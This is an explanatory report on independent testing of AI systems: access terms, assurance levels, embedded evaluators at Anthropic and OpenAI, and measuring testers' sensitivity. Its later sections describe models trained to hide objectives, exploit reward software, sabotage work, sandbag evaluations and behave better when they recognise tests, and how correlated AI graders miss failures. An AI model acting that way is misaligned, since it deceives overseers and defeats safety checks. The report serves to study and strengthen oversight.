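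When the tester and the company disagree about access, Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation. If the company still refuses access without a good reason, they recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable inference, as in financial auditing. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft and put its objections on the record.

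Finally, the agreement should protect the tester and employees from retaliation. The tester should keep its access for a fixed period whatever it publishes, and employees who answer its questions within the rules should not have to fear for their jobs.

Not every certificate needs all of these terms. The refund agent's tester probably needs only the agent, its order records and the shop's complaints file. For the most capable models, some of the terms may eventually become law. In April the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed draft EU rules on evaluations of general-purpose models. The draft would let the European Commission demand access to weights and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. These powers would belong to the Commission, so a tester invited by a developer would still have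 to negotiate its own terms.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The access a tester needs depends on how heavily people will rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be. At AAL-1, the auditor typically spends a few weeks with black-box access to one system and takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor gets grey-box access, interviews staff, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

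At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, with white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything. Someone other than the company must pay. AAL-4 is designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. It uses unannounced inspections, checks on the computer hardware, and several audit teams that don't depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

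| Level | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
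| AAL-3, high | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

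Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended that all frontier AI get at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2.

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it samples are representative. Its report may therefore reassure a customer who worries about carelessness, but it should do little to reassure someone who suspects the company of lying.

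Money is probably not the main obstacle to higher levels, since several million dollars a year looks affordable beside the $1 billion or more that Anthropic plans to put into embedded evaluation. Qualified people and the company's consent are harder to get. The entries in the "can detect" column are expectations rather than test results. As far as I know, nobody has planted cherry-picked results in a company's files to see how often an AAL-2 audit would find them.

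### Embedded testers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their embedded programmes a month apart, and the terms differ greatly. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme in detail. Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

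| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Embedded testers | METR (six people) | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and internal tests, which vary by tester |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | From Apollo, information that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems; OpenAI also decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
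| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague on alignment risk, within the same limits | Apollo talks to approved staff and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Testers publish after redaction; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a conclusion |
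| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions |

METR is the only tester in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that testers in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic lists freedom to publish as one of four conditions for evaluating frontier models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access, so the lowest tier doesn't meet Anthropic's own standard. When reading an outside review of Claude, it helps to check which tier the reviewer was in.

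At OpenAI, Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can verify this from the logs, it can use it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm embarrassing facts about itself.

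Transluce's six-week pilot, due to begin in early December, has a stricter limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce will report every request it made for further access and whether OpenAI agreed, a term worth copying because it at least shows readers where Transluce was not allowed to look.

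METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR thinks such testers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

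METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. Its internal access goes beyond that level in places but falls short of AAL-3, because an AAL-3 auditor would have full information about every model and Anthropic can withhold architectural details. Transluce's pilot is about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but its staff will see internal documents that such an audit wouldn't normally cover, including material for OpenAI's safety cases.

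Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Several outside researchers say the November terms fall well short of this. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praises the choice of testers and welcomes the work, but he too concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

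OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson says testers can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the testers are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but standards were no further along when Altman made the pledge. OpenAI's programme has one advantage over Anthropic's top tier, because four organisations with different specialities may notice different things. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and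 its terms will show whether the access is getting deeper.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Testers who rely on employees for information also depend on how the company treats those employees. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

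Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also said they feared the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to speak openly.

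OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders refer to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They deny that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and say OpenAI remains committed to embedding outside assessors. They did not describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the allegation concerned sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, though OpenAI says the misconduct went further.

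The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may know of a serious violation that it can't fairly discuss, or it may have used a vague rule to remove critics. Either way, employees now have reason to be cautious with METR and the other testers, especially if they don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

A better access agreement would reduce the problem under both accounts. It would list what employees may share, name someone who can answer quickly when they are unsure, and protect anyone who follows that person's advice. To discipline an employee over contact with a tester, the company would have to put the allegation in writing and let someone outside the management chain review it. The company could still fire an employee who had leaked secrets.

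### Bank examiners and the risk of capture

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell's employer sells security services, but he is surely right that six people will have to leave a lot unread.

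Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't refuse to show them its books or dismiss them after a harsh finding. But American examiners' reports and ratings are confidential by law, while METR can publish. Because METR can't issue orders as an examiner can, it has to rely on publicity, which makes its right to publish even more important.

Testers who work inside a company also risk capture, which means gradually coming to see things as the company does. They get to know its staff, learn why each shortcut seemed reasonable, and may hope to work there. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former banker, to study its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Many of the staff he interviewed thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and some said that speaking up inside the Fed was discouraged.

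Even a large resident team can miss what a company doesn't show it. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades run from its London office, although dozens of examiners were assigned to the bank. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its regular reports and that the regulator had been slow to follow up.

Closeness can still be worth the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an embedded team finds 80% of serious problems, but capture leads it to play down a quarter of them. Readers would then learn about 60% of the problems, twice as many as from a distant tester who finds 30% and reports them all. The distant tester would inform readers better only if the embedded team played down more than five-eighths of what it found. I don't know of any real figures for AI.

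Banking regulators try to limit capture by moving lead examiners to another bank every few years. US law also makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. METR could copy both rules. A newcomer may need months to learn a developer's systems, so it would be better to stagger the rotation. If METR replaced two of its six people every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months and most of the team would always know the systems.

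Secrecy makes capture harder to notice. According to Infobae, Anthropic's arrangement walls off the six from the rest of METR, including researchers who work on other projects with Anthropic. This protects the company's information, but colleagues who might notice the team becoming too sympathetic to Anthropic can't read the team's evidence. Anthropic could let one or two METR employees who never work in its offices read everything the six have read, under the same confidentiality rules.

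## Measuring which failures the tester misses

A tester with full access and an unrestricted right to publish may still report no serious problems because it isn't good at finding them. To tell its report apart from one based on a thorough search, readers need to know the tester's sensitivity (the share of real problems it finds), which AI testers rarely publish.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of the systems that come to a tester are unsafe, and the tester wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe, and 855 of the safe ones pass. The number of unsafe systems that pass with them depends on the tester's sensitivity:

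| | Sensitivity 40% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe systems that pass | 60 | 10 |
| Safe systems that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a system that passed is unsafe | 6.6% | 1.2% |

A pass from the weaker tester lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to only about 6.6%, while a pass from the stronger tester lowers it to about 1.2%. A customer who thought 10% far too risky should probably still refuse a system passed by the weaker tester, yet the two testers' certificates might be worded identically.

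The same calculation is easier to reuse with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by:

(1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

The multiplier is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, for the weaker tester and about 0.11 for the stronger one. If a tester flags safe systems as often as unsafe ones, the multiplier is 1 and a pass doesn't change the estimated risk. Readers who disagree about how risky a system was before the test can still use the same multiplier. Someone who initially put the risk at 50% would lower it to about 39% after a pass from the weaker tester, or just under 10% after a pass from the stronger one.

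### How forensic laboratories test their examiners

Forensic laboratories have long measured their experts' errors. A firearms examiner compares the marks on bullets or cartridge cases and decides whether the same gun fired them, and a jury can't check the answer. Accredited laboratories therefore have to take regular proficiency tests, in which the organiser knows which gun fired each bullet.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that examiners generally get 1% or less wrong on a major American provider's firearms tests. Lawyers and examiners often cite such results in court. But the tests are usually easy for a competent examiner, and the provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

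Most of these tests are "declared", meaning that the examiners know they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a paper on veterinary laboratories, explains why this makes their work look better than it usually is. A laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although it would analyse a real sample only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories recalibrating their instruments and stopping other work until the test is over. A declared test therefore shows a laboratory's best work, which is mostly better than what its customers get.

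In 2023 the American provider had about 280 examiners compare four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and nearly everyone ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches and about half were "inconclusive", which the provider accepted as correct partly because it was the most common answer. Excluding the inconclusive answers, more than a third were wrong. Some examiners said afterwards that they had assumed at least one bullet must match.

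In another study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons designed to be challenging. Their estimated false match rate on non-matching items was under 1%. The same profession's measured rate is thus under 1% or about 19%, depending on the test, so any published error rate reflects the test material as well as the people tested.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which is independent of the police, also tests its examiners without telling them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how it mixes mock cases into ordinary work, aiming for about 5% of the total. Staff from a separate quality division fire the bullets, often from guns the police were about to destroy, and package them like real evidence. They mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, so they can tell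 afterwards which gun fired each one. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory runs blind tests in six sections, in addition to the annual tests that accreditation requires.

In 51 mock firearms cases up to June 2021, the examiners made no false matches and never wrongly ruled out a true match, but they answered "inconclusive" about 40% of the time. They identified 267 (69%) of the 386 pairs that came from the same gun. The laboratory doesn't count the other 119 as errors, which is reasonable because it had deliberately included damaged and poorly marked bullets. But for a detective trying to link two shootings, each one is a missed link. Likewise, if an AI tester writes "insufficient evidence of danger" about a system with a planted fault, that should count as a miss in measuring its sensitivity.

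Second opinions need the same secrecy. One examiner declared a false match in 2023, and a colleague who knew his answer checked it and agreed. Scurich and Albright cite the only study of such checks in firearms work, which found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion.

### Running a blind test on an AI tester

As in the test of overseers, an organiser plants cases with known faults in the tester's normal work. The organiser should be someone the tester neither employs nor reports to, such as an accreditor or another testing organisation, and should keep secret which cases are planted and how many there are.

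The kind of failure the organiser plants depends on what the tester examines. If the tester reads records of an AI agent at work, the organiser can add records in which the agent disobeyed its instructions. If the tester audits a company's safety work, the organiser can add a misleading test summary to the files, with the company's consent. The organiser can also train a model to have a fault. Someone has to keep a list of everything planted, so that none of it ends up in a published report about the real system.

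The faults should range from obvious to very hard to find. If the tester finds all of them or none, the organiser learns little about the limits of the tester's ability. The published result should give the detection rate for each kind and difficulty of fault, along with the false alarm rate, the hours spent and the access the tester had. The organiser should repeat the exercise when the tester changes its methods or starts testing a new generation of models.

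The value of a pass is also uncertain when only a few faults are planted. If a tester finds eight of ten, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 49% to 94%. In the earlier example, where the system had a 10% prior chance of being unsafe, a pass from this tester could lower that chance to anywhere from about 0.7% to 5.6%.

Houston can hide one mock case among about 20 real ones, but an organisation that evaluates a few frontier models a year would probably notice if one were fake. Planted records are much easier to hide. If somebody had added 50 records with known contents to those from the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators, who used AI agents to help read the records, could have reported how many of the 50 the agents missed.

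### Searching a model for a hidden objective

AI researchers have run similar tests, called auditing games, with whole models. One group trains a model to have a fault and another tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The software supposedly favoured odd habits such as recommending films for no reason, so the model adopted them.

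Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* reports that the teams' methods included studying the model's internal activity, manipulating its prompts and analysing its training data. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. This suggests that access made a large difference, but only one team had restricted access, so part of the difference could be skill or luck.

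A later replication is consistent with this. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a publicly available model to have the same objective. Methods that relied only on the model's output failed to reveal it, but the researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it was exploiting the flaws. They didn't run the game again with new teams, so they don't know whether this pattern would have been enough for a team to identify the objective.

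Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an agent with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so running many agents helped less than one might hope. Anthropic says individual agents tended to fixate on their early ideas.

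Anthropic tried two other kinds of agent. One built tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it. Another held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review many suspicious conversations to see them. The percentages also measure different tasks, and checking for a named behaviour is much easier than discovering an unknown one. A certificate that nothing was found usually depends on discovery.

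In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how often an investigator finds a hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

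The tools that looked inside the models did worse than the best tools that used only their output. This is consistent with the four-team study, since people may make better use of internal access than the small AI model that investigated here. That model often ignored a useful tool or misread its results. Internal access therefore doesn't ensure that a tester will find faults, and an accreditor should measure how well the tester finds them rather than which tools it has.

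AuditBench also gave its agent two advantages that a real tester lacks. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. Because the set included no sound models, the results don't measure false alarms.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models to classify. They had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and the other two were sound. The researcher does similar work in Anthropic's real audits before a release. He had two hours and the results of an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, and he classified all five models correctly.

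The automated agent's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the other two's sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but averaging thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An outside tester who receives only a developer's average scores could therefore miss a failure that appears in the developer's records.

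Finding three out of three saboteurs is encouraging but weak evidence of high sensitivity. A tester that finds only 37% of saboteurs would still find all three about 5% of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result covers only the kind of saboteur that is easiest to find.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A test of dangerous capabilities relies on the model performing as well as it can. If the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, a low score may hide an ability that would have stopped the release.

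*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether its own staff could detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose on some tests. After 160 person-hours of work, another team caught one underperformer, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. According to a LessWrong post, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the second team wrote in its report that the underperformer it missed was "the only model that should be deployed."

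A pass was misleading in this game, because the only model that passed was one of the two that should have failed. Counting only the underperformers would have given a sensitivity of 50% and missed the false alarms, which were the more serious problem. Five models and one team are far too few to estimate a general detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

The team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it also improved some of the honest models. So an improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

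A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to prove that it underperformed deliberately. The tester can give the model a little training on correct answers and then score it again. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that this may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where perfect answers are hard to write. The tester also needs permission to train the model, which outside testers don't always get. If the developer refuses, the certificate should state that the tester could not rule out deliberate underperformance.

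### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It reduces a tester's sensitivity if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary runs. A tester who runs it 300 times has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model recognises 90% of the runs as tests and behaves well in those, only the other 30 can reveal a failure, and the chance of seeing one falls to about 45%, although the tester would still report 300 runs.

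Recognizing a test can also lead to false alarms, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do something harmful because it believes nobody can get hurt. But missed failures are usually the greater worry in certification.

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In OpenAI's model o3, the rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and further experiments indicated that recognizing a test made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

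*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites other figures from 2025. Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such figures are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

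Li and colleagues measured more directly whether models can recognize a test. They collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model on how often it ranked a test record as more test-like than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

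A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and may not act on that recognition if it does. The researchers consider their scores an upper limit on how often models would recognise tests unprompted, provided the models answered honestly. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not reflect how any one company's customers use a model. Even so, a tester can no longer assume that a recent model will mistake a test for real work.

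To reduce the problem, testers can build tests from real requests and measure how easily models tell the finished test from ordinary use. Li and colleagues recommend publishing that measurement alongside the safety result. Testers need realistic records to build these tests, and the developer usually has the best ones, so the access agreement should include them.

Planted faults will reveal this loss of sensitivity only if the planted models also behave better when they recognise a test. If a planted saboteur misbehaves just as readily in tests as in real use, a tester could find it every time and still miss one that behaves better when tested. Treutlein and colleagues list saboteurs that notice tests as future work.

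### Whether planted failures resemble real ones

The main objection to all these measurements is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, or just different from them. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this about their own 56 models. Training a model narrowly to have one behaviour can leave clear traces inside it, while a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse.

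Real underperformance could also be easier to detect than the planted kind. The AI Security Institute suggests that a model that underperformed for reasons of its own would probably have to reason about when to do it, which might give it away. So testers can't correct for the use of planted failures just by subtracting a few points from the measured detection rate.

AuditBench shows that a tester's success rate depends on how the faults were planted. It used different training methods to give models the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A tester that chose its own test models could more than double its published sensitivity by picking the easiest group, and would have a commercial reason to do so. The organiser should therefore choose the faults, plant them using several methods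 and report the results for each group separately.

Faults that arose naturally can provide a partial check. A developer may have an old version of a model with a serious fault that the developer discovered late and never disclosed. It could give that version to a tester that doesn't know about the fault, to see whether the tester finds it. This avoids the need for artificial faults, but it covers only faults that somebody eventually found.

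Two testers can also examine the same system separately and compare the problems they find. Suppose tester A finds 30 real problems, tester B finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. B found 12 of A's 30, so its sensitivity is about 40%. This method doesn't require planting problems, but the estimate is reliable only if the testers' findings are statistically independent. If both tend to notice the same obvious problems, the estimate will be too high.

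The objection is stronger against good results than bad ones. Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument, where passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field, but failing is a reason not to trust them. Similarly, a tester that misses easy planted faults shouldn't certify anything, while one that finds them all may still miss natural faults of another kind.

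Readers can allow for this by calculating the chance that a system is dangerous despite passing, at more than one sensitivity. With a 10% prior chance of danger and a 5% false alarm rate, that chance is about 5.4% if the tester finds 51.3% of failures and about 8.3% if it finds 22.2%. A reader who doesn't know which group the real failures resemble should plan for the higher figure.

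## Using AI models as graders and second reviewers

Testers often have AI models, called AI graders or LLM judges, do much of their reading, and then use another model or a person as a second reviewer. The second reviewer adds little if it misses the same failures as the first.

### Why testers use AI graders and how one works

The main reason to use AI models as graders and reviewers is that there is too much material for people to read. Anthropic monitors the AI agents that do research and engineering inside the company. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time staff. An AI model can read a transcript much faster than a person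 can, and for much less money.

To build a grader for the shop's refund agent, the tester starts with a rubric, a set of written marking rules. One rule might be "Fail the record if the agent paid a refund more than 30 days after delivery, unless the item was faulty." The tester then writes a prompt containing the rubric, the shop's policy, one record, and instructions for the model to quote the relevant evidence and then give a verdict of pass, fail or unsure. Software repeats the grading for every record.

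Before relying on the grader's verdicts, the tester compares them with labels from experienced staff, who mark a few hundred records without seeing the verdicts. The tester then works out the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate. If only 1% of records are failures, a random sample of 300 will contain about three, so the tester should add known failures. If the grader misreads a rule, the tester can reword the rubric, but should then measure again on fresh records.

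The agent under test writes much of what the grader reads. If the agent writes that a refund complies with the policy, the grader may accept this without checking, so the known failures should include some in which the agent makes false claims of this kind.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose the refund agent wrongly counts the 30 days from the customer's complaint instead of from delivery. A grader built on the same model may misread the policy the same way and pass every one of these refunds. The same training can produce the same misreading without any collusion between the two models. A grader from another developer may make the same mistake, since developers train their models on much of the same public text.

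Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of failures, and a record counts as caught if either flags it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If their errors are correlated, they both miss more:

share both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 20% and r at 0.5, the result is 4% + 0.5 × 16%, or 12%. Among 1,000 real failures, the counts would be:

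| Correlation (r) | Failures both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 72 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 40% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a tester who assumed independence would expect 40 failures to get through, and 120 would.

The tester can estimate the correlation by giving both reviewers the same cases with known answers, such as seeded faults. Suppose that out of 200 known failures, each reviewer misses 40, and 24 of these are the same. They both miss 12%, which is 8 percentage points more than independence would produce. Dividing 8% by m(1 − m), or 16%, gives a correlation of 0.5. If the reviewers miss different shares, a and b, the formula becomes:

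r = (share both miss − a × b) ÷ √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The estimate is imprecise unless the tester has many known failures. If both miss 24 of 200 known failures, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 8% to 17%. If both miss six of 50, it runs from about 6% to 24%.

Reviewers' errors can also correlate because some failures are harder to spot. If half the failures are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, each misses 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss the same 6.25% of failures, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. A positive correlation therefore doesn't prove that two models learned the same mistake. The failures get through whatever the cause, but replacing one grader with another developer's won't make the hard failures easier to spot.

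### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. One dataset held 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

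Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question appear to share an error. But this wouldn't easily explain why models from the same company agreed more than others. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement on wrong answers in the larger set and about 2 in the smaller set. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

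Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. So a tester who uses an older model to grade a new one, without an answer key, may underrate the new model. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that could make the new model look safer than it is.

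Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. To answer this, they needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are good. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

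error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers who each miss 20% of the failures, and who both miss the same 12%, both catch 72%, so they agree on 84%. If their misses were independent, they would agree on 68%. Their error consistency is their agreement above chance, 16 points, divided by the most it could be, 32 points, which gives 0.5. This equals the correlation between their misses because they miss equally often.

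Goel and colleagues refined this into a measure called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". Two models that choose different wrong answers don't count as agreeing. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two options count as partly agreeing. For each question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. They then average these sums over all the questions and adjust for chance as before. A score of zero means that the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

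The researchers then gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine models acting as judges. The judges marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model, from the Chinese developer Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a large Llama model, from Meta, to be 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

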